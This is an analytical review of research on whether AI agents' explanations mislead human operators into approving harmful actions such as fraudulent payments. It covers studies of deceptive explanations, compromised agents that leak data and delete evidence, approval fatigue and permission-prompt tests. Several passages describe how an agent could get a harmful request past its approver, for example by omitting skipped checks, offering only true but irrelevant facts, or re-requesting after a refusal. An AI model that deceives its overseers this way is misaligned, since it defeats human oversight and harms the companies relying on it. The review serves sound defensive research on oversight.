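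Other differences make an approval easier to win. Many participants started out opposed to the proposal they discussed, whereas an operator who approves nearly every request is already inclined to approve the next one, so the agent only has to avoid raising doubts. The AI's average effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but a payment goes through as soon as the operator clicks "approve", so the operator doesn't need to stay convinced. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, unlike a company's own agent. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

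The experiments therefore give little idea of how many extra harmful requests operators would approve, but they are strong evidence that a language model can be persuasive enough to mislead them.

### Ranking the mechanisms

No participant in these experiments was asked to approve an agent's action, so this ranking compares only the evidence that each mechanism raises belief or compliance, from strongest to weakest.

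1. Repetition. Many studies support it and the effect is moderate, but it works on clumsy statements as well as polished ones.
2. Expressed certainty and length. The evidence comes mainly from one study with older models, but the effect appeared with all three of them, and the task resembles judging an agent's explanation.
3. The number of claims. The experiments were large and well run, and they leave little doubt that AI systems can persuade. It is less certain that the number of claims is the reason, and this mechanism concerns how much an agent writes more than how it writes.
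4. The form of a reason. The effect was large for small favours and absent for large ones, in a single old experiment on compliance.
5. Ease of reading. The original effects were small or came from small samples, and careful repetitions mostly failed to find them.
6. Humanlike manner. Researchers have tested this thoroughly, and on average it did not increase trust. A synthetic voice is a partial exception, but most approval requests are silent text.

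Premise 3 describes explanations as "fluent" and "confident". The evidence that people believe confident wording is considerably better than the evidence that they believe fluent wording, so an operator has more reason to be wary of "I am sure" than of good prose or a friendly greeting.

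## Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

Premise 3 is that a confident explanation increases reliance even when the explanation is wrong. There are decent reasons to expect the opposite, because an explanation gives the operator something to check. If the invoice agent asks for €18,400 and explains that the supplier "has updated its bank details", a bookkeeper who spoke to the supplier the day before may know that this is false. Without a stated reason, the bookkeeper would have little to disagree with. Explanations could help in this way if bad proposals come with bad reasons and people notice them.

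People may treat the presence of reasons as a sign that an answer is right, which could lead them to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Testing for this effect requires a comparison group that sees the same answers without explanations, and some well-known studies lack one.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in all the studies they reviewed, the AI was considerably more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but they would have been right 87% of the time if they had always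 agreed with the AI.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage, and some saw both of these and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a sentence or two of argument.

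On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer got 88%, and explanations produced no significant improvement on the other tasks either.

This flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers wrote the explanations for the logic questions themselves, with the help of a preparation book, so clumsy machine-written text can't be the reason for the result there.

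The book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone would not have made most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have realised early that the AI was unreliable. An operator rarely gets such prompt feedback. For example, a company may not discover a fraudulent payment until the real supplier asks for its money.

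Bansal and colleagues analysed written comments from about 330 people who had seen an AI's explanations. Only 17 described using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said the explanations helped them read faster.

The pattern seen with older kinds of AI also appears with language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports two studies in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses from language models.

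### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) responded to this discouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, arguing that earlier experiments had mostly used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task. Someone who must read a whole passage to check the AI's explanation might as well answer the question unaided, or save the effort and accept the AI's answer.

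On this account, people weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain from it, though not always consciously. A simple version for an operator is that a check is worth making when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the check would reveal a harmful request, L is the loss it would prevent and c is the cost of checking. For the phone call about the invoice, the two sides are equal at a chance of about 1 in 5,500, so an operator who thinks fraud is rarer than that can sensibly skip it.

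An explanation can encourage or discourage checking. Showing the old and new account numbers side by side encourages the operator to check them by making them easier to compare. The statement "I have confirmed the new account" discourages checking because it only makes the operator think an error is less likely.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could discover the mistake. The researchers varied several things:

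- Difficulty: on small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, which were very tedious to solve by hand, it reduced overreliance.
- Form: the written list of turns was no better than having no explanation, whatever the size of the maze.
- Visibility of the error: when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.
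- Reward: people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Fifteen people is a small group, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did not preregister that experiment. But the results are consistent with each other, and they make it hard to argue that people always defer to machines. They also count somewhat against the worry that explanations lead people to approve wrong answers, because people were no more accepting of the written list than of the answer alone. However, the list only gave turns, and persuasive prose might have a different effect.

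Explanations had a better chance of exposing wrong answers in the mazes than they do in approval requests. The researchers made sure that each explanation accurately showed the route to the suggested exit, including any wall it crossed. An agent that skipped a check can leave that out of its explanation, and then nothing in the explanation shows the operator the omission.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. For example, an approver can't confirm that an account belongs to a supplier by reading an explanation on the approval screen, and still has to phone the supplier.

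### Convincingly wrong explanations

Fact-checking is closer to an operator's work than solving mazes is, because people have to decide whether to believe a written claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people 20 claims each, all written to be hard to verify and half of them false. One group saw only the claims, and the other four groups each had a different kind of help. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

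The last column of the table applies signal detection theory to these averages. Disagreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as refusing a request, even for people who did not see the verdict.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
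| The passages, the verdict and the explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had its explanations did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they evidently did not suspect a problem. A company looking only at the overall results would still reasonably choose explanations over passages, because people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

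People were 8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with the passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations improve average accuracy if the AI is wrong less than about 30% of the time. An agent that handles invoices is probably wrong far less often than that, so explanations could raise an operator's average accuracy while making the operator worse at catching the rare harmful requests, which are the reason for the approval step.

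Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy on ChatGPT's mistakes from 35% to 56%, but lowered their accuracy on its correct verdicts from 87% to 73%. People mostly became more inclined to disagree with ChatGPT. Their d′, a measure of how well they told correct verdicts from wrong ones, hardly changed. Each group had only 16 people, so the d′ values are rough, but they give no reason to think that the second argument improved people's judgement.

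When people with only the explanation did catch a mistake, the most common reason (41%) was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, it rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also found that people relied less on incorrect responses when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Operators can't count on this clue, because the story model that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval stopped contradicting itself but hardly became more accurate.

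Si and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the word "false" alone might have misled people nearly as much as the full explanation did. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) included this comparison. 1,192 Americans rated how true they thought 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, then saw an AI's feedback and could revise each rating. About half of them saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while the others also saw a reason. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

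When an AI gave the wrong verdict on whether a headline was true, adding reasons made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less than the verdict alone did. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Neither a reflective style of thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people. However, they did find an explanation less credible when its reasons, even if true, would not have supported the verdict.

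One pair of explanations suggests why honest ones might be at a disadvantage. A false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had announced no such event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. A writer can add as many details as they like to an invented story, but often has few to include in a truthful denial. An invoice agent that truthfully writes "I could not reach the supplier" also has few details to include.

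The trivia results warrant some caution because an example that Danry and colleagues print is mislabeled. It counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation was right. One mislabeled item among 28 would change the trivia results only a little, and it doesn't affect the headline results. Those have a separate limitation, which is that the explanations came from GPT-3, an old model, although the researchers had selected its better explanations.

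### Explanations written to mislead

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) comes closest to studying the attack that OWASP describes. It considers an "adversarial explanation attack", in which the attacker can't change an AI's answer but can change how the AI explains it. The study's 205 participants, recruited from an American university and an online work platform, each went through 40 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with the AI's answer and an explanation, usually two to five sentences long. The answer was right for ten questions and wrong for thirty.

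A language model wrote all the explanations, using the same range of styles for right and wrong answers. The researchers then removed the explanations another model rated least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

To measure the damage, Fan and colleagues define a trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a style of explanation s, it is

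ΔT(q, s) = average trust in the explanation of a wrong answer − average trust in the explanation of the right answer

The gap is well below zero if people can tell right answers from wrong ones. If it is zero, they trust both equally, and if it is positive, they trust wrong answers more.

| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong answers, right answers) | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
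|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0%, 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 19.9%, 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Their view of AI in general | 14.4%, 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong and right answers almost equally. Those who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling them apart, but they gave only about a fifth of the ratings.

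Difficulty had a similar effect. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers 0.20 points more than right ones. This may be because the wrong options in exam questions are often popular misconceptions, which are easy to make plausible to someone who half remembers the subject.

The results also varied by subject. In biology and medicine, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76), and the same was true in business. In politics and history, they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.71 against 5.00). Fan and colleagues suggest that people are more vulnerable in fact-driven subjects, where explanations can sound authoritative. But history is also full of facts, and a simpler explanation is that most people know more about history than about physiology.

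People generally trusted neutral explanations that resembled expert writing and cited evidence the most, and trusted explanations that used flattery or expressed sympathy less. This fits the finding that a humanlike manner does not reliably make people trust a chatbot. The study's ranking of particular combinations of styles is much less dependable. With 126 possible combinations, each had an average of only about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones, so chance alone could easily put a combination at the top.

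The advantage of citations seems to conflict with *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. The results probably differ because people in that study could use the sources, whereas most of Fan and colleagues' participants had little chance to look up a citation and could be influenced only by its presence. Fan and colleagues' software warned participants whenever they left the survey page, and the researchers excluded nine people who had left it more than five times.

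### How much the trust ratings show

Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations preserve nearly all the trust that people give to sound ones. However, every participant saw an explanation with every answer. Without a group that saw answers alone, the study can't show whether the explanations created the trust or whether people would also have given an unexplained wrong answer a trust rating of 4.5. The study therefore tests whether people can distinguish explained wrong answers from explained right ones. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Danry and colleagues provide better evidence that adding an explanation increases acceptance.

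Trust was also modest. The rating was 4.53 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and nobody had to act on it. Fan and colleagues treat the rating as willingness to rely on the answer, but in their sample question participants rate how much they trust the explanation. Someone could find an explanation clear and well supported and still doubt the answer.

The lack of a significant difference between 4.53 and 4.59 doesn't prove that the two are equal, but any true difference is probably small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so right answers in this group are unlikely to have an advantage of more than about a fifth of a point.

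A bigger problem is that the researchers sorted the ratings by the reason participants gave. Someone who recognised an answer as wrong would tend to choose "own knowledge", so their rating would not count in the explanation group. The ratings in that group therefore came disproportionately from people who did not know the answer, which helps explain why they trusted right and wrong answers equally.

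The comparison across all ratings avoids this problem. Participants trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This result is less striking than 4.53 against 4.59, but more reliable. Even with the knowledgeable participants included, people were poor at telling when the AI was wrong.

By the study's own measure, people who already trust AI strongly were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they were also the most lenient. Their trust in wrong answers was the highest of any group, at 4.61, but they rated right answers 5.78, and that gap of −1.17 was the widest. The study also concludes that they are among the most vulnerable. Whether they would approve more harmful payments depends on how much trust they require before clicking "approve", which the ratings don't measure.

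Fan and colleagues expect their estimates to be a lower bound for more complex settings, which can add time pressure and other cues. They may be right, but the estimates could also be too high for those settings. Participants faced unfamiliar exam questions, had little opportunity to look anything up and bore no responsibility for the outcome. An operator can open the record, knows some of the suppliers and may have to answer for a lost €18,400. On the other hand, three-quarters of the study's answers were wrong, which should have made participants more suspicious than an operator whose agent is nearly always right.

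### When an explanation helps

Explanations help people catch wrong answers if people can easily check the explanation or already know the subject. Easy checking explains why the highlighted mazes helped, as did explanations that visibly contradicted themselves. Prior knowledge explains why explanations helped on the easy exam questions, and probably on the book reviews. Without an easy check or prior knowledge, people tend to accept more wrong answers along with more right ones. The second half of premise 3 is therefore true in a common situation, but not of explanations in general.

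Whether an explanation helps an operator catch a wrong answer depends on what the agent writes and what the operator already knows. Suppose the invoice agent wrote: "The new account number comes from an email received on 3 June. It differs from the number on the last paid invoice. I have not contacted the supplier." The operator could check the first two statements within a few minutes, and would know from the third that someone still needs to contact the supplier. If the agent instead wrote "I have confirmed the new account", the operator would have nothing specific to check. Someone who has dealt with the supplier for ten years might still question the claim because they know that the supplier announces such changes by letter, but a temporary replacement who doesn't know this would have no reason to.

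Even when an explanation is easy to check, a compromised agent can choose to offer only true facts for checking, such as the late fee. An operator who confirms them will probably feel safer about approving the payment, despite having learned nothing about who owns the account. The maze experiments could not expose this weakness.

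## What people notice and approve when they supervise agents

Premise 4 is that operators approve harmful actions they would otherwise refuse. To test it, researchers need to have people supervise an agent that does something harmful and record whether they approve it. Several recent studies have had people supervise such an agent, but some measured only what people noticed, not what they approved.

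### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people through a website for paid research participants. Most used AI frequently, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each spent about 40 minutes on the study and did three work tasks with an agent's help. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task without telling the participants.

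| Participant's task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Produce cover letters for job applications | Put an odd foreign spelling in a letter |
| Choose the best candidate from several CVs | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications |
| Produce a medical report from a patient's depression questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a job candidate's code | Gave a flawed assessment |
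| Answer a question using sources from the web | Stopped searching and made up citations |
| Get advice on adding a software package to a project | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a medical appointment and then a flight | Put the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Review and answer emails | Sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Choose between ways to travel | Added $10 to one company's price |

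Participants also received one of three kinds of warning:

- Disclaimer: a notice about possible risks, shown once at the start.
- Constant reminder: a small icon and warning beside every response from the agent.
- Interrupting alert: a dialog that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

Every group received a warning, but only 24% of the people who got the disclaimer noticed it, so that condition was close to having no warning. Participants then answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, and asked people who gave either answer to describe what they had seen.

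People noticed something in 8.6% of cases with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. They correctly identified the attack in 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Before the study, 75.9% said they often or always check what AI systems produce.

The result for the alert is perhaps the most worrying, because a dialog stopped people at a suspicious output and made them respond, yet in three-quarters of cases they reported nothing unusual. Some may have thought the alert meant the system was protecting them. Among people who missed the attack, those who had seen reminders or alerts more often reported that their trust in AI had grown, and one wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

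### What the percentages count

The paper reports the sizes of its three warning groups inconsistently, as 101, 103 and 99 people in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables.

The percentages match the tables only as shares of tasks, not people. 8.6% of 183 people would be 15.7 people, but everyone did three tasks, and 47 of the resulting 549 tasks is 8.6%. The other two figures are 36 and 45 tasks out of 180 each. The total is 128 of 909 tasks, or 14.1%, which matches the overall rate in the paper. The group sizes in the text would give an overall rate of about 18%.

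The share of people who suspected something was higher than 8.6%. Another of the paper's tables shows that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. A company should still care more about the share of tasks, because an operator who questions one fraudulent invoice but pays two others has not protected it well.

The mismatch also weakens the comparison between warnings. Li and colleagues report randomly assigning people to three balanced groups, a procedure that would almost never put 183 people in one group and 60 in each of the others. If the tables are right, the groups may have differed in other ways too. The differences in results are large, so the warnings probably helped, but it is uncertain by how much.

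### Noticing is a rough measure

Participants reported what they had noticed from memory, so the rates may be too low. Someone might have seen the strange spelling in the cover letter, decided it was harmless and forgotten it. But the rates may also be too high, because asking people about anything unusual gives them a reason to suspect something. The questionnaire for the cover-letter task also disclosed the manipulation soon after asking whether participants had noticed it. If the other questionnaires did the same, participants were on their guard when they answered about later tasks.

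No participant worked with an honest agent, which is a bigger gap in the design. We therefore don't know how often people would have answered "unsure" when nothing was wrong. A constant reminder about risk might make people report more suspicions without making them better at recognising an attack. The rise in correct identifications from 2.7% to 17.2% is better evidence of a real improvement, unless the alert revealed part of the answer.

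Some of the harm was also hard or impossible to see in the output. The email agent deleted both the attacker's request and its own reply, so a participant who read every remaining message would have found nothing. To notice the inflated fare, participants had to look up the price elsewhere. By contrast, anyone could check a made-up citation by trying to open it.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert in the web search task, and from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. If the 60 people who saw alerts were spread evenly over the three sets of tasks, each set had 20 people and 15% is three of them, so the figures for individual tasks are imprecise.

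Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that people know when a task is risky but don't act more safely. This probably goes too far. In the questionnaire they print, for the cover-letter task, participants rate the attack only after reading a description of it. If the medical questionnaire had the same form, the high rating shows only that people recognised the danger once it was explained to them, and they may not have recognised it while working.

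The study has even weaker evidence for its claim about experts. With the disclaimer, people with advanced technical experience noticed something in 6.8% of tasks (14 of 207), compared with 9.6% (33 of 342) for everyone else. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". Even if every task were an independent test, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. Technical participants may also have done different tasks from the others, because the set with the medical task and the two coding tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds.

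In the coding tasks alone, 0% and 9.1% of technical participants noticed the attacks, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% of other participants. These percentages are consistent with groups of 22 and 37 people, so the 9.1% would be two people.

*Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with a programming agent, found the opposite. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects that the available tests did not reveal, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only seven people were advanced, but the trend matches the earlier finding that experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced ones. Knowing the subject probably helps when the harm is in the work itself. HAT-Lab provides little evidence that expertise makes people worse at noticing a compromised agent, but it also gives companies no reason to assume that their technical staff will notice one.

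### Noticing and approving can come apart

An operator can stop an attack without understanding it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that used websites with manipulative designs, such as terms hidden far down a page. Participants often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through all the terms, and so avoided manipulations they had never identified. The same people might have scored badly on HAT-Lab's measure of correct identification.

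An agent's explanation can also take up an operator's attention, even if it is accurate and the operator does not find it especially persuasive. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed too fast.

*Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to measuring approval, because participants had to decide when the agent's code was ready to hand over. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In the other 43 they handed over faulty code, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had been told in the instructions that passing the tests did not prove the code was correct. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into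 the repair.

The most direct evidence on whether people approve harmful actions comes from Anthropic, which had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the rest approved. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

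The testers had less to lose than an operator at work because they were using a test environment rather than their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to justify making automated approval the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the catch rate alone can't show how well they distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones. If they refused harmless commands about as often as Claude Code's ordinary users do (3%), their d′ was only about 0.8.

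Some evidence suggests that harmful actions also get past people in real work. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users choose their mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Flagged sessions are unusual, so 6.3% is not the rate in ordinary use.

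This evidence makes a good case that people approve harmful actions, but it does not establish the "otherwise" in premise 4, because Anthropic reports no comparison between prompts with and without an explanation. If 86% of people already approve a dangerous command when routinely clicking through prompts, even a perfectly persuasive explanation could raise that figure by only 14 percentage points. Explanations could do much more damage where operators normally read the prompts and refuse some of them.

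### What approval rates mean

In its first account of automatic mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, slightly below the later figure of 97%. Many actions don't trigger a prompt, because users can tell the software to stop asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

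Rates like these are weak evidence of poor oversight when nearly every request is harmless, as some simple arithmetic shows. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, f the share of harmless requests the operator refuses and m the share of harmful requests the operator approves, then

approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h × m

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public API were irreversible. This figure can serve as an illustrative value for h, though most irreversible actions are not harmful and some harmful ones can be undone.

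Suppose an operator gets 1,000 requests, eight of them harmful, and refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 refusals include all eight harmful requests or none of them. If the share of harmless requests refused stays the same, going from catching every harmful request to catching none raises the approval rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A company can't tell from the approval rate whether its operators catch harmful requests, so it has to plant some, as Anthropic did.

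These rates also shouldn't be treated as evidence about explanations, because most of the prompts contain little that could persuade anyone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Proposals with more information are usually whole plans or changes to files. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands, which suggests that they read the plans, though they may just want the work done differently.

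As people gain experience with an agent, they more often let it act without asking for approval. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

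Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than neglect. That is plausible, and may be a good tradeoff for reversible work, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more harmful actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have more occasion to interrupt an agent that never pauses for approval. If the agent has already sent a payment, an interruption comes too late.

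People also seem to supervise agents less on more complex tasks. On the developer interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It could not see whether its customers had people checking the work later, so the real gap may be smaller.

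### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Testers who reached 50 prompts might have been faster and less careful to begin with, which could account for part of the drop.

The decline described as "fatigue" can have several causes besides tiredness. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper argues that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. This matters for premise 4 because an attacker can benefit from habit without convincing the operator of anything.

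People aren't always aware that they have stopped checking an agent's work. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one user of coding agents knew they weren't evaluating the work and called it a problem of discipline. Another suspected that, when very busy, they might stop checking without noticing.

Checking less can be reasonable too, since a long run of harmless requests is evidence that the next one will be harmless. But a run of 50 is weaker evidence than it seems. If 6% of an agent's requests were harmful, an operator would have about a 5% chance of seeing 50 harmless ones in a row. A good session so far is a poor reason to skip reading a command that could wipe a database, especially when reading it takes a few seconds.

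A visible failure may restore people's attention, but perhaps not for long. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task whose tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to prevent the decline. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, most of whom were very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. People who had heard of more incidents were no more careful. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did, for six of seven types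 of action. These results are self-reported, and people who work under a strict process may just be more honest about departing from it. Still, a company can't infer from careful code review that its developers are equally careful when an agent asks to run something.

Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide, and a few reports belong to both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

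OWASP's launch post describes neither of these problems. With automatic approval, the agent never had to persuade anyone, and with an uninformative prompt, it told the user too little. An accurate explanation might have helped both groups of users. The reports come from people who suffered damage and chose to describe it, so they can't show how often each cause occurs in general. They show that an approval step can fail without any misleading explanation.

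*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If that way also needs approval, the operator gets another request and could conclude that approving is the quickest way to stop being asked.

### The missing experiment

Searches of recent research turned up no experiment that gives comparable people the same harmful request with and without a misleading explanation. The nearest design is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which compares how well a person approving each action, automated review, and rules that users write in advance block actions beyond what the user wanted. Its permission prompts describe the action without recommending approval, so it does not test the effect of a recommendation.

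Other studies supply different pieces of the experiment.

| Study | Harmful action by an agent? | Measured approval by a person? | Compared with and without an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No, what people noticed | No |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Yes | Yes | No |
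| Fan and colleagues | No, wrong exam answers | No, trust ratings | No |
| Danry and colleagues | No, wrong verdicts on headlines and trivia | No, ratings of truth | Yes |
| Anthropic, automated checker | Yes | No, approval by software | Yes, but tool results changed too |

A good test would give each operator a queue of realistic requests, nearly all harmless, with the record available to anyone who opens it. One request would be harmful. It should be only one per person, because an operator who catches the first will be on guard for the next. The researchers would randomly assign people to one of three versions of the queue:

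- The action alone, such as the payee, account number and amount.
- The action with an accurate explanation, such as "The account number comes from an email. I have not contacted the supplier."
- The action with a misleading explanation, such as "I have confirmed the new account."

In the version with misleading explanations, the harmless requests would need equally confident explanations, or people could spot the harmful request by its style. The version with accurate explanations would show whether any extra text changes approvals or only misleading text does. The researchers would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, to tell whether people are approving more of everything or struggling to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Placing the harmful request early for some people and late for others would show whether the explanation still matters once people have stopped reading.

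The number of people this experiment requires depends on how careful they already are. If 86% approve the harmful request without an explanation, as in Anthropic's test, and the misleading explanation raises this to 91%, the researchers would need about 640 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If operators are more careful, and the explanation raises approval from 60% to 75%, about 150 per group would be enough. Anthropic has already run a test with 1,053 people in which no dangerous command could do any damage, so neither size nor risk is a serious obstacle.

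## What makes an approval a real check

An approval carries information only if the operator approves harmful requests less often than harmless ones. A single ratio measures this:

R = share of harmful requests approved ÷ share of harmless requests approved

The odds that an approved request is harmful equal the odds before approval multiplied by R. The strict operator in the earlier example approves 20% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones, so R is 0.21 and an approval cuts the odds of harm by nearly four-fifths. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. If they also approved 97% of harmless ones, as ordinary users do, their R was 0.89, and an approval cut the odds of harm by only 11%. For someone who approves everything, R is 1, so the approval step adds a delay without changing the odds of harm.

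An operator needs four things to do much better than that:

- a view of what the action will really do
- evidence that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones
- time to look at the evidence
- freedom to refuse without a penalty

The request to pay €18,400 meets the first condition only if the screen shows the account number itself rather than "the account on file". It fails the second either way, because the request would look the same whether it came from a supplier who had changed banks or a criminal posing as one. The phone call would supply the evidence, but it takes five minutes, and the operator has forty requests a day.

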